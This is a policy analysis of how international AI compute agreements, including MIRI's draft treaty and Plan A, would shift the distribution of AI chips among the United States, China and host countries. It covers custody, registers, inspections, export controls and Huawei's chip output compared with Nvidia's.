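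Chips hosted abroad can be at risk whatever the host intends. On March 1, 2026, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centers in the Middle East. Brookings points out that no agreement with a host state can guarantee the physical safety of the chips. A country that took custody of American chips would become responsible for defending them, and might ask the United States for help.

Brookings plans to spend nine months studying which kinds of work can safely go to which countries, and it doesn't conclude that American companies should stay at home. This paper only sets out the problem, so it doesn't estimate how likely any of these dangers are. Google's charitable arm, Google.org, paid for the project, and Google owns more AI compute than any other company.

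Distinguishing between training models and serving users would also help under a custody agreement. Chips that answer users' questions work better near those users, while training can happen almost anywhere. If American companies trained their models at home and used foreign sites mainly to serve foreign customers, host custody would threaten their sales abroad more than their ability to develop new models.

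### Chinese work on foreign chips

Chinese companies have the opposite problem, because they use chips abroad that they often don't own. Alibaba and ByteDance were training models in Southeast Asian data centers by late 2025, according to Semafor's *China tech giants move AI training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025). *中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升*, a Chinese press report by 华尔街见闻 from August 2026, explains that people in the industry call this arrangement "train abroad, run at home". Companies do the demanding work of training in foreign data centers and serve their customers from weaker chips in China. Many of the contracts run for five to seven years, according to the Carnegie Endowment, so a custody agreement could take effect in the middle of them.

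For a long time, Chinese companies could usually use chips in foreign data centers legally. American export controls covered the shipment of chips, and a Chinese company that sent its work over the internet to a data center in Malaysia wasn't shipping any. It could still break the law if it was on an American sanctions list or hid its identity. In early November 2026, the Chinese developer Moonshot AI was reportedly seeking the same kind of remote access to Nvidia chips in Europe (Hess, 2026, *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds*).

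The United States closed much of this route later that month. A foreign data center now needs an American license to rent a Chinese company more computing capacity than about 750 H100s provide, 정 reports. The rule also covers Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, and existing providers have until February 2027 to get a license or stop. Nvidia had already told foreign cloud providers to earn at least 51% of their revenue outside China, according to Udinmwen (2026), *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*.

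Moonshot expects that losing its foreign compute would stretch the time between its major models from six months to more than a year. The Chinese government objects to such restrictions in general. In July, a White House official accused Moonshot of training on Nvidia chips in Thailand to get around export controls. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman replied that turning technology and trade into political tools served nobody's interests.

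A custody agreement wouldn't have to end these rentals. Malaysia could take custody of its data centers and still rent them to ByteDance, and it would have a commercial reason to. The danger for China is a stricter agreement. If the agreement capped the number of chips each country may host, every chip rented to a Chinese company would count against Malaysia's allowance. If it let hosts turn away foreign users, the United States could press them to turn away Chinese ones. Unless the agreement guaranteed remote access, China would depend on the goodwill of governments that also want American chips.

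A territorial rule would give China custody of smuggled chips, which reached its soil in violation of American law, but not of the chips it rents abroad. IFP estimates that the two groups are almost the same size, at 22% and 24% of Chinese compute. The United States might therefore refuse to recognize smuggled chips at the baseline date, while China might demand something in return for the rented ones.

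### What would the hosts gain?

Host countries would gain authority, but they might not gain much computing power. Malaysia's state of Johor had contracts for less than 400 megawatts of data center capacity at the end of 2023 and for more than 2,300 by 2026, 华尔街见闻 reports. Much of that growth depends on foreign customers. DAMAC, an Emirati company that had reportedly supplied Alibaba with Nvidia computing, cancelled a $49 million land purchase in Malaysia the day after the new American rule took effect.

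Owners could react to a custody agreement in the same way. An American cloud company that expected to lose control of its foreign chips could build its next data center at home, or ship chips back before the baseline date. A rule that gave host states more control could then leave them with fewer chips, and the United States with a larger share of chips, counted by location, than it has now.

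## Would declaring and inspecting chips stop the distribution from changing?

A register of chips doesn't stop anyone from buying more, so whether the distribution can change depends on an agreement's rules for moving, selling and making chips. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at MIRI doesn't limit how many chips a country may hold and lets members trade them fairly freely, but it restricts chipmaking machines much more tightly. Under these rules, a country that is behind could catch up by buying chips, if others were willing to sell, but would find it hard to do so by making its own.

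Two bodies would run the agreement. The Executive Council, with only the United States and China as members at first, would set policy by consensus. A technical body would keep the registers, send the inspectors and approve transfers, and either government could veto its decisions. Other countries might join the council later, but until then they couldn't block anything.

### Article V: the chips that already exist

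Article V applies to any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s. One standard server with eight B200s exceeds that limit. Each country has 120 days after the agreement takes effect to move such clusters into declared facilities and register them. The register lists the location, type and number of the chips, how they are connected and, where possible, their serial numbers. Countries must update it at least every 90 days. If the world's stock of chips keeps growing about 2.5-fold a year, it will grow by a quarter every 90 days.

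Large data centers stay where they are, in private hands, but chips in small clusters may have to move to a larger site. This fixes where existing chips are kept, but a country can still add as many as it likes if it declares them.

The definition of a cluster covers any set of AI chips above the limit, whether or not they are running. China would therefore have to register the 600,000 Nvidia chips stored in Hong Kong, if the agreement treats Hong Kong as part of China. The Gulf states would have nothing to register for their half-built data centers until the chips arrived.

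A country that wants to move registered chips, even between two of its own cities, must give 14 days' notice and wait for the technical body's approval. An American cloud company could bring its chips home from Malaysia before the agreement took effect, but afterwards it would need approval. This rule is the part of Article V most likely to keep each country's share of chips fixed, though it matters less each year as new chips outnumber old ones.

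### Article VI: new chips and the machines that make them

Inspectors would follow new AI chips from the factory to a declared facility. Any factory they couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips until the technical body was satisfied with the monitoring arrangements. There would be a presumption of approval for sales within or between member countries, and a presumption of denial for sales to countries outside the agreement.

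The presumption of approval helps China less than it seems to. Under it, the technical body would normally approve a sale that a buyer and seller have already agreed on, but the American government wouldn't have to allow the sale. The United States could sign the agreement and keep its export controls. It could also veto the technical body's approval of a particular shipment. China would have the same veto over shipments to the United States, which gets most of its AI chips from Taiwan, so each side could retaliate.

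Transfers of chip-making equipment carry no presumption of approval. The Executive Council must agree to each one, after judging whether the receiving country might divert the machines or leave the agreement. Scher and colleagues are stricter about equipment than about chips because a chip is useful for only a few years, while a factory can make chips for many years. They worry especially about a country that joins, builds up a chip industry and then withdraws.

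Since the council works by consensus, the United States could stop China from importing advanced lithography machines for as long as the agreement lasts. The rule also covers transfers inside a member country, so China could stop a Dutch machine from going to a new factory in Arizona. But the American veto is more valuable, because American companies could keep getting chips from Taiwan's factories, while China needs more factories of its own if it can't buy the best foreign chips.

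Article VI also allows the council to limit the world's annual production of AI chips. The limit is meant to allow replacement of old chips and "modest expansion for approved applications", but not a stockpile that would help a country break out. The clause doesn't divide the permitted production between countries. It is optional, and China could refuse a limit that would hold it in second place.

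The effect of a disagreement between the two governments therefore varies from clause to clause. If the council is deadlocked, there is no production limit, so the supply of new chips keeps growing, but no chip-making equipment can be transferred.

### Article VIII: research

Article VIII bans research that could lead to superintelligence or undermine verification, and the ban extends to research into better AI chips. The ban would not affect existing chips, but it would keep the quality of new ones from improving.

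The ban could favor either side, depending on how inspectors treat a country that is catching up. The average AI chip in China seems to have about half the capacity of the average chip elsewhere. If the ban stops only work that goes beyond the world's best chips, Nvidia can't improve its designs while Chinese companies catch up to its current ones. If it stops every country from improving on what it makes now, China is left with weaker chips unless it can import better ones. China would care about this wording at least as much as about anything in Article V, which takes no chips away from it.

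| Clause of MIRI's draft | What it governs | Does it stop shares from changing? |
|---|---|---|
| V: declare clusters above 16 H100-equivalents | Stock | No, because countries may add chips |
| V: approval for transfers | Stock | Partly, for chips already installed |
| VI: sales of chips between members | Flow | No, but a seller's government may refuse |
| VI: limit on annual production | Flow | It slows change, and only if the US and China both agree to it |
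| VI: transfers of chip-making equipment | Means of production | Yes, if either government withholds consent |
| VIII: research into better chips | Means of production | It depends on whether followers may catch up |

Countries that stay out of the agreement would end up much worse off than under a freeze. They couldn't buy chips from members, and their old ones would wear out. They could still rent computing in member countries, though Scher and colleagues suggest that members could ban this too. The draft uses access to chips as a reward for joining, so it is designed to change the distribution at the expense of outsiders.

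### New chips under Plan A

AI Futures Project's Plan A would also leave chips in their home countries. The United States and China would send auditors to each other's monitored data centers, which Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* calls "whitesites", until each government was confident that it knew where almost all of the other's chips were. The target is to locate at least 98.5% of China's chips. Auditors in chip factories would make sure that new chips also went to whitesites.

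The rule that every new chip must go to a whitesite doesn't specify whose whitesite. Unless another part of the deal divides the chips, they will go to whoever can pay for them and get an export license, much as they do now.

There would be many chips to divide. In the discussion below AI Futures Project's announcement, readers describe a plan that holds back new algorithms and lets AI improve mainly through more computing power. One participant would rather restrict the supply of compute and leave algorithms mostly alone, and thinks this could gain 15 to 30 years in many scenarios. The choice between these plans affects the distribution of chips as well as the pace of AI. If countries keep building data centers, their shares can change within a year or two. If the supply of chips is small, even a generous allocation to the country that is behind takes much longer to change the shares.

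Some critics fear that Plan A would change the balance of power too much. A reader of the newsletter from Forethought, a research organization, praised an argument that the plan empowers China and asked how a deal could preserve the current balance. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that verification can't give either state a reason to stay in the agreement as technology and relative power change. This is a problem for any rule that lets shares move, because the United States might leave an agreement under which its lead was disappearing, though China might refuse to sign a freeze.

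The 98.5% target also favors the larger holder. The world had about 22 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. China's 10% would have been 2.2 million, so meeting the target there would leave 33,000 unaccounted for. Meeting it for the American 72% would leave about 240,000. Scher and colleagues argue that the danger comes from the number of unmonitored chips, not their proportion. By that standard, equal treatment would mean finding a larger percentage of America's chips than of China's.

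### How fast can a share change?

A country's share next year depends on its share now, its share of the new chips, and how much of next year's stock is new:

next year's share = (1 − r) × present share + r × share of new chips

Here r is the fraction of next year's stock that is new chips. If r is 0.6, the country's share next year is 60% of its share of the new chips plus 40% of its share of the old ones. The formula assumes that chips wear out at the same rate everywhere. A country with older chips would lose them sooner and end up with a slightly smaller share than the formula predicts.

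We can estimate r from recent growth. The world's computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, according to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*. If no chips wear out, a stock of 100 units becomes 260, of which 160 are new, so r is about 0.6. Growth has been faster in the past. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* estimated that capacity had grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, which gives an r of 0.7.

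Epoch AI also reports that the capacity added each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 and has recently grown more slowly, doubling every nine months. It sees hints of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant. If total capacity eventually grew only 1.5-fold a year, r would be one third, and shares would change more slowly even without an agreement.

The four cases below are illustrations, not forecasts.

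| Case | r | Present share | Share of new chips | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open market | 0.6 | US 72% | 78% | US 75.6% after one year |
| No new chips | 0 | US 72%, China 10% | none | No change |
| Replacement production, half to the US and half to everyone else | 0.25 | US 72% | 50% | US 57% after four years |
| Replacement production, no chip exports to China | 0.25 | China 10% | 2% | China 4.5% after four years |

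The open market case assumes that the United States keeps taking 78% of new capacity, as it reportedly did in the first half of 2026. After one year its share of the total stock is 0.4 × 72 + 0.6 × 78, or 75.6%. After two years it is 77%, and it never passes 78%, because a country's share of the stock always moves toward its share of new chips. If these figures are right, a treaty that only recorded chips would allow the American share to rise, while a complete freeze would hold it at 72%.

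If nobody makes new chips, r is zero and every share stays the same. This is the freeze that critics of custody have in mind. Scher and colleagues mention a production ban as an alternative in case inspectors can't track new chips, but they prefer to let production continue because the chips have so many safe uses. In practice, even a ban might not keep shares constant. If the United States has bought more of the newest chips, its stock will last longer and its share would grow as older chips elsewhere fail.

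In the two replacement cases, factories make just enough chips to keep the world total constant. A quarter of the stock wears out each year, so r is 0.25. When the United States gets half of the new chips, its share falls to 66.5% after one year, 62.4% after two, 59.3% after three and 57% after four. The United States doesn't have to give up any working chips, but after four years it has about a fifth fewer than it started with.

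The last case has the same level of production, but China can't import chips, and its own factories supply only 2% of the world's new ones, an assumed figure. China's share falls from 10% to 8% in the first year and to 4.5% by the fourth. An agreement with these rules could leave every existing Chinese chip in Chinese custody and still cut China's share by more than half.

Limiting production slows changes in countries' shares of chips but doesn't determine which countries gain. In a growing market with an r of 0.6, a rule that gave the United States only half of new chips would bring its share to 58.8% in one year. Under replacement production, the same change would take more than three years. For China to go from 10% to 20% in one year, it would need about 27% of new chips in the growing market but half of them under replacement production. A country that is behind therefore needs a much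 larger share of new chips to catch up at the same rate once production is limited.

The most natural way to share out replacement production is to let each country replace its own worn-out chips and no more. This would also be the most effective freeze, because each country's share of new chips would always equal its share of the existing stock, so the distribution would stay the same every year. MIRI's draft doesn't adopt this rule, but negotiators who agreed to limit production to replacement and left the details for later might well end up with it, since it takes nothing away from anyone.

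These calculations use H100-equivalents, which understate the value of new chips for running AI models. Li finds that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the same year that computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. By that measure, r was nearly 0.8. A country that gets most of the new chips would therefore pull ahead of a country left with old chips, in useful capacity, faster than the register showed.

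### Building before the count

If an agreement ties future rights to the chips a country holds on the baseline date, everyone has a reason to get more before then. Under a rule that lets each country replace its own chips, a country can keep replacing any chip that arrives by that date for as long as the agreement lasts. A chip due later brings no such right and may never be made.

Countries could also raise their shares more easily before the count than after it. Suppose the world's stock grows from 100 units to 250 in the year before the count, and factories then replace a quarter of it each year. One percentage point of the 250-unit stock is 2.5 units, which is 1.7% of production in the year before the count and 4% of each year's production afterwards. Even if an agreement let countries compete for replacement chips, a government that waited would need more than twice as large a part of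 a year's production to gain the same point.

A rush would probably favor the United States. Chip factories take years to build, so extra demand in the last year would mainly determine who got the chips, and American companies have more money and face fewer export controls. China already has building plans that a baseline date could cut short. James (2026) reports in *China drafts $295 billion plan to build national AI data center grid* that a draft plan would spend $295 billion on a national network of AI data centers, 80% of it running on domestic chips. The plan runs to 2028, though China may not be able to make enough chips by then. A count in 2027 would probably miss many of the chips planned for the network.

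China has also been holding back Nvidia chips waiting in Hong Kong that it could count among its holdings. If Beijing expected its holdings on a certain day to set its allowance for a decade or more, it would have a strong reason to admit those chips and order more.

MIRI's draft gives countries less reason to buy chips early, because its register doesn't set allowances. A government might still do so if it expected the council to limit production later. Countries have a much stronger incentive to buy chip-making machines early, because every transfer of these machines after the agreement takes effect needs the consent of both the United States and China. A rush for machines would also be more harmful than a rush for chips, because factories built with the extra machines would increase chip production for years.

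Negotiators could reduce the rush by choosing a date that has already passed. Inspectors would then have to reconstruct old holdings from sales, customs and company records, and governments would argue over smuggled chips and shipments in transit on that date. A surprise date would be fairer in principle, but two governments can hardly negotiate in secret while thousands of companies keep ordering chips.

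Countries may also declare too many chips or too few. A country that expects its allowance to depend on its holdings will want to count broken chips and empty buildings, while a country planning a secret project will want to leave out working chips. Friedman lists baseline declarations among the things the parties to Plan A would still have to trust, even though the plan aims to make trust unnecessary. MIRI's draft addresses one version of the problem by counting a broken chip as working until inspectors certify its destruction. If a production limit allowed new chips only to replace those certified as destroyed, a country couldn't hide an old chip, report it as worn out and claim a replacement.

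### Why inspectors prefer a few large sites

Inspections need no new technology. Scher and Thiergart point out that they could begin immediately, but only if inspectors can get into the data centers. Inspecting a million H100-equivalents would take far more inspectors, cameras and travel if the chips were spread across a thousand data centers of 1,000 rather than ten of 100,000. Small sites are also harder to find. Scher and colleagues are unsure how easily inspectors could find a data center with 1,000 chips, and think that finding one with fewer than 100 could be quite difficult.

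The draft therefore lets the technical body require a country to gather its chips into fewer facilities. It also suggests that inspectors should be able to get from an airport with international flights to any site within 12 hours. Consolidation is also intended to deter cheating, because if a country broke the agreement, others could disable a few large sites more easily than many small ones.

The large sites need not be in the United States, since China could put its chips into a few enormous data centers and be just as easy to inspect. The pressure to consolidate would fall mostly on countries with few chips. The United States and China together have about 82% of the world's AI compute, so inspectors could cover most of it in two countries. If the other 18% is spread over about 28 countries, they average less than 1% each, and each needs its own legal arrangements and inspection visits.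 Under MIRI's draft, the United States and China would also pay the technical body's regular budget, which gives them a reason to prefer fewer host countries.

The draft's wording may allow consolidation across borders, because it requires countries to put their chips into fewer facilities without explicitly requiring those facilities to be on their own territory. A small country with a few hundred chips might find it cheaper to place them in a neighbor's declared data center and use them remotely. It would still own and use the chips but would lose custody of them, and its share of chips by host country would fall to zero. A company deciding where to put new chips might also expect quicker approval for a declared American site than for a new site in a country without inspectors.

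Companies are already building bigger sites for reasons unrelated to inspection. The world's biggest AI data center had about 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024 and 300,000 by June 2025, and Epoch AI finds that the record has doubled about every seven months. All the record holders it names are American. The inspectors' preference would therefore strengthen a trend that already favors the United States.

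Security is another reason to spread chips out. The reader who commented on Forethought's newsletter suggested that several smaller sites might be safer than one massive data center, because an attack couldn't shut everything down at once. A site that is easy to disable when its owner cheats is also easy to disable when its owner has done nothing wrong. A government that expects such an attack, or that has few chips to lose, may resist putting them all in one place.

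The case for concentrating chips could weaken if they could reliably report their location and use from anywhere, because inspectors wouldn't need to gather them into a few buildings. Scher and colleagues think mechanisms secure enough for this might take two to five years to develop, and perhaps another one or two years to add to existing chips. An agreement signed before then would have to rely on physical access. If it treated consolidation as temporary, small countries could host chips again once remote monitoring worked, but by then most of the world's chips would be new and many would already be in the large sites.

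## Would the American lead last without an agreement?

Without an agreement, the United States would probably keep a large lead in AI compute until at least 2030. Over the next two or three years, its lead over China is more likely to grow than to shrink. But the main forecasts stop by 2031, while the agreements under discussion would last until 2040 or for decades.

Whether a freeze helps or hurts a country depends on how its share of compute would have changed without one. Suppose an agreement holds China at 10% of the world's AI compute. If China's share would otherwise have dropped to 5% by 2030, the agreement doubles it. If its share would otherwise have reached 30% by 2040, the agreement leaves China with a third of what it would have had. The same agreement could therefore help China in its first years and hurt it later. A government that expects to gain ground has little reason to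 accept a freeze, so the United States and China could agree on one most easily if each was pessimistic about its own prospects.

### Huawei's output and Nvidia's

Huawei designs most of China's AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million of them in 2026, while Nvidia will make 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are also much weaker, so its output would amount to about 880,000 H100-equivalents and Nvidia's to 23 million. Huawei would therefore produce less than 4% as much compute as Nvidia, or 6% at the top of Epoch AI's uncertainty range.

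These figures compare two chip makers, so they give only a rough estimate of a country's share, which depends on the chips it hosts, whoever made them. Huawei accounts for about 80% of the AI compute that Chinese companies produce, so their total output would be about 1.1 million H100-equivalents. If Nvidia makes two thirds of the world's new capacity, as it has of the existing stock, the world will add about 35 million in 2026, and Chinese companies would supply about 3% of that. China hosts about 10% of the existing stock. If it got no foreign chips, its share would fall to about 6% in a year.

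A freeze of shares wouldn't automatically prevent that fall in China's share. To stay at 10%, China would need 3.5 million of the new H100-equivalents, about three times what its own companies make. A rule that only capped China's share at 10% wouldn't help it. China would gain if the agreement also let it import the missing chips, or limited the United States to China's growth rate. Under that limit, the United States could add only about 8 million H100-equivalents in 2026, instead of the roughly 27 million it would add at its recent share of new chips.

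McGuire reached a similar conclusion in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, soon after the US government announced in December 2025 that it would allow H200 sales to China. In a forecast based on the higher public estimates of Huawei's production, Huawei's output falls to 1% of Nvidia's by 2027. In a second forecast, deliberately generous to Huawei, it is 5% of Nvidia's in 2025, 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

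McGuire wanted to keep export controls and so had a reason to play down Huawei's progress, but the generous forecast allows for that. It put Huawei's 2025 output at 800,000 chips, twice the highest public estimate, and Epoch AI now thinks Huawei did make that many. Epoch's estimate for 2026 is halfway between McGuire's two forecasts. Huawei has therefore made more chips than most analysts expected, but it is still far behind because its chips are weak.

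The gap between the best American and Chinese chips is also growing. Nvidia's B300 can perform almost seven times as many operations per second as Huawei's Ascend 950, and Epoch AI expects the gap to reach about 17.5 times in 2027.

China seemed to be catching up in July 2025, when *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) found that the gap in processing power had narrowed from about tenfold in 2018 to threefold. Blablová and Rahman also thought that Chinese chips might match Western ones within a generation in memory bandwidth, the speed at which data moves between memory and processor. But Huawei's best chip of 2026 moves 4 terabytes per second, while Nvidia's new Rubin moves 22. The gap in processing power has also grown, partly because the newer comparison uses 4-bit arithmetic, for which Nvidia has optimized its latest chips, and the older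 one used 16-bit. Blablová and Rahman were right, though, to doubt that better designs would be enough, and they expected manufacturing limits and poor software to hold China back for the rest of the decade.

### Why memory comes first

Huawei's most urgent shortage is of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and supply it with data. Chinese companies bought more than 10 million foreign stacks before American controls took effect, and Epoch AI expects these to run out in 2026. Only about 240,000 of the 1.5 million chips Huawei will make this year use Chinese HBM. Another 750,000 use slower memory, and the rest depend on the stockpile or smuggling.

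Using only Chinese HBM, Huawei would make about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, or 1% of Nvidia's output. This estimate is low because it leaves out smuggled memory and the slower memory in half of this year's chips.

Epoch AI splits the gap in total compute output into two factors that multiply together: how much usable memory each company gets and how much compute it attaches to each gigabyte.

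| Nvidia's advantage over Huawei, counting only Chinese HBM | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable memory | 73 times | 11 times |
| Compute per gigabyte of memory | 2.7 times | 9 times |
| Total compute | about 200 times | about 100 times |
| Total memory bandwidth | 71 times | 32 times |

Chinese memory makers are catching up quickly, but Nvidia's better processors cancel much of the gain. By 2028, weak processors would hold Huawei back almost as much as the memory shortage.

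The last row matters because running AI models often depends more on memory bandwidth than on arithmetic. By that measure Huawei would reach about 3% of Nvidia's output in 2028. An agreement that counted H100-equivalents would miss some of China's progress.

The gap in total compute halves between 2026 and 2028, so Huawei's purely domestic output grows faster than Nvidia's. China's share of the world's stock could still fall during those years, because 1 or 2% of new chips is well below the 10% of the stock it holds now.

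### How could China catch up?

China's surest way to make more AI chips is to make more high-bandwidth memory (HBM). CXMT, China's largest memory maker, made HBM from about 5,000 silicon wafers a month at the end of 2025, and the research firm SemiAnalysis expects 100,000 a month in 2028. In Epoch AI's optimistic scenario for 2030, Chinese companies process 2 million memory wafers a month, well above the 1.4 million that some analysts forecast, and use 30% of them for HBM. Huawei could then make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents a year. Nvidia would still make about seven times as many, even if its output didn't grow after 2028.

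Smuggled memory would still leave Huawei far behind Nvidia. If Huawei smuggled in ten times its entire domestic supply of memory in 2028, at a cost of over $40 billion, its output would rise to about 11% of Nvidia's.

Better processors require better lithography, the process that prints circuits onto silicon. China can't buy ASML's extreme-ultraviolet machines, so its leading chip manufacturer, SMIC, uses older ones and fits about half as many transistors into the same area as TSMC does. CNAS's *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026) links to a Reuters report that describes an apparent Chinese prototype of an extreme-ultraviolet machine. But factories need many machines that run reliably, and Epoch AI doesn't expect China to have useful ones until after 2030.

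Huawei plans to get around this by stacking layers of circuits. The company calls the method LogicFolding and is starting with phone chips, which are small and run cool. The first AI chip to use it is due in 2030. Large chips are hard to stack because a defect in either layer can ruin both. Epoch AI calculates that, at a defect rate typical of phone chips, about half of two-layer phone chips would work, but only about 1% of two-layer chips of the largest size. China can still import most of the tools for a two-layer stack. Nvidia plans to stack its own, denser circuits in 2028.

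Until then, Huawei can join many weak chips into one large system. Its new system connects up to 8,192 chips, while Nvidia's standard rack connects 72. This makes it easier to use weak chips for large models, particularly models that divide their work among many specialized parts. But messages between distant chips may have to share crowded links, and Huawei hasn't published measurements of how much this slows them.

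McGuire dismisses these systems because Huawei could make only about 600 of them by 2027, while Nvidia makes almost 300,000 racks. That comparison exaggerates the gap, because Huawei's 600 systems would contain about 5 million chips and Nvidia's racks about 22 million, little more than four times as many. Most of Nvidia's advantage comes from its chips being more powerful.

Software could also improve quickly. The Chinese developer DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei chips, but the training run failed even though Huawei sent engineers to help. Yet the shortage of Nvidia chips gives Chinese developers a strong reason to fix such problems, and each fix makes the existing chips more useful. A register of H100-equivalents wouldn't record this gain.

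Epoch AI concludes that Huawei may eventually catch up if it beats Nvidia at stacking, improves its software, gets access to an advanced manufacturing process and greatly expands production. It considers this unlikely by 2030 and gives no date.

### China's electricity and America's grid

McGuire says China generates at least as much electricity as the United States and needs more of it for the same amount of AI. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's future in AI, puts Chinese companies' share of the world's AI compute at about 11.5% when measured in gigawatts of power but only 5% in H100-equivalents. By these figures, China uses about two and a half times as much power as the rest of the world for the same amount of computing. Plentiful electricity lets China run inefficient chips, but it can't make up for a shortage of chips.

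American companies have the reverse problem, since they can get chips but may have to wait for power. *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment paper by Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), uses a financial model of a 100-megawatt data center to compare ten possible host countries. In the United States, opening a year late costs about $540 million, or more than 5% of the data center's lifetime value, while doubling the price of electricity costs about $440 million. Companies should therefore prefer a country with expensive power available now to one with cheap power next year.

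This makes the American position less secure than one would expect from its share. A project takes about 24 months in the United States and 22 in the United Arab Emirates, and these two countries lead the ranking. If American projects took a year longer, the United States would fall to fifth, behind the Emirates, Finland, Canada and India. Phillips-Robins and colleagues report that permitting rules, political opposition and limits on grid capacity are all getting worse.

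The ranking compares how attractive places are to investors and doesn't forecast their shares of compute. It is also based on sites smaller than those where companies train their largest AI models. The United States received 78% of new capacity in the first half of 2026. As a rough illustration, if grid delays sent a quarter of that abroad for a year, the American share of total capacity would fall from 72% to about 64%.

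Little of it would go to China, which isn't among the ten countries in the model and can't freely buy the chips. Grid delays are therefore likely to benefit mainly the Gulf states, Canada, India and parts of Europe. American companies would still own many of the chips, but under national custody the host countries would control them.

### How much depends on export decisions?

The American government could change China's share faster than Huawei can, by allowing chip sales. McGuire considered a case in which Nvidia sells China 3 million H200s in 2026. That would be more compute than China could make in a year until 2028 or 2029, and more than three times Huawei's actual output for 2026. The sale would be only about 9% of Nvidia's production.

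In January 2026 the Commerce Department made such sales possible, though not on that scale. Officials had previously refused licenses by default, but under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), they now review applications case by case for chips up to roughly the level of the H200. The seller has to certify that American customers won't wait longer for their orders and that an independent American laboratory will test the chips. Its total shipments of a product to China also can't exceed 50% of its shipments of that product to American users.

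The 50% limit resembles an allocation rule, except that one country wrote it and can change it. The Bureau of Industry and Security says the conditions are meant partly to keep China's computing capabilities from exceeding America's.

CNAS estimated that the limit would let China buy about 850,000 H200s, half the number sold to American users. This assumes that Nvidia had sold about 2 million and that perhaps 85% went to American users. A similar AMD chip would raise the total to the equivalent of almost 900,000 H200s. The allowance will hardly grow, since American customers have moved on to newer chips. If American compute keeps tripling every year, the United States would extend its lead even if China bought its full allowance.

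Washington approved ten Chinese buyers, each reportedly for up to 100,000 H200s (James 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*), which gives another estimate of the total, about 1 million. However, most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland, so even full use of the licenses would have given China custody of far fewer than a million chips.

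Very few H200 chips reached China. AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) reports that in July the official in charge of American export controls told Congress there had been "minimal exports". By August, ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). By November, several large companies had about that many. On November 17, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, announced without giving a reason that the company had stopped shipping licensed chips of this generation to China and had no current plans to resume, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

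Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of the licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on October 25. A year earlier, a server with eight H200s cost about $300,000 in China, or roughly $37,000 per chip. At that price, $2.4 billion would buy about 65,000 chips, or somewhat more if Nvidia sold them without the rest of the server.

This casts doubt on the reported stockpile of 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong, a figure from two unnamed people. If that quarter's sales had included all of them, each chip would have sold for only $4,000. Some may have come through other sellers, or Nvidia may not have counted them as sold, but the figure could also be much too high.

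The last column below divides each figure by about 57 million H100-equivalents, the world total at the end of 2026 if it grows by 35 million this year.

| H200s for China | Number | Percentage of world AI compute |
|---|---|---|
| McGuire's scenario for 2026 | 3 million | 5.3% |
| Ten buyers with 100,000 each, partly outside the mainland | 1 million | 1.8% |
| CNAS's estimate of the American limit | 850,000 | 1.5% |
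| Reported stockpile in Hong Kong | 600,000 | 1.1% |
| Reported upper limit on Beijing's approvals | 200,000 | 0.4% |
| Rough estimate from Nvidia's sales, August to October | 65,000 | 0.1% |

For most of 2026, Beijing restricted China's purchases of Nvidia H200 chips more than Washington did. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that the head of American export controls pressed staff to approve sales faster. AsiaOne reports that Chinese officials allowed companies to buy limited numbers for training and told them to prefer Chinese chips for running models.

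McGuire explained China's earlier refusal of the weaker H20 chip as a tactic to win access to better ones. That explanation looks less convincing now, because Washington offered better chips and Beijing still refused most of them. CNAS suggested that Beijing also wanted to maintain demand for Huawei's products. If so, China is accepting a smaller share of AI compute now because it hopes to have a larger and more secure share later. A freeze signed in the next few years would come after China had given up the chips but before it saw the benefit.

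China may be making a partial exception. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 cards, which are weak enough to comply with the export rules. At list prices the order is worth over $35 billion, about fifteen times the licensed sales Nvidia reported. Assuming each card has a fifth of an H100's capacity, 3 million would add as much compute as the whole reported Hong Kong stockpile.

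A single year of chip exports wouldn't change the balance for long. Three million H200s would be about 5% of the world's compute at the end of 2026 and about 2% a year later, if the total kept growing 2.6-fold a year. Controls on chipmaking equipment and memory have a longer effect, because they limit what China can make every year. Epoch AI attributes much of Huawei's disadvantage to these controls. The American lead therefore depends partly on American policy, and a different administration could weaken it without any treaty.

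### Other countries to 2031

Europe 2031 forecasts each region's share of AI compute in 2031, measured in gigawatts. It puts China at about 15%, up from 11%, Europe at a little over 5%, and the rest of the world outside the United States at about 11%. That leaves just under 70% for the United States. The forecast builds on work by the AI Futures Project, including unpublished work that is the source for the rise in China's share.

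China's four-point gain in its share of the world's gigawatts may not bring a larger share of computing power. If Chinese hardware stayed as inefficient relative to everyone else's as it is now, 15% of the world's gigawatts would provide about 6.5% of the world's computing power, measured in H100-equivalents. The figure would be lower if Nvidia's advantage grew as Epoch AI expects. So Europe 2031's forecast of a rising Chinese share and Epoch AI's forecast of a widening gap can both be right.

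The shares also mix two kinds of count. China's starting figure covers the chips Chinese companies own, while Europe's covers data centers on European soil. The forecast for Europe adds up known and announced projects and assumes companies will finish most of them. Europe's share rises to 8% in 2028, then falls as other regions build faster. France would have over a third of the European total in 2031.

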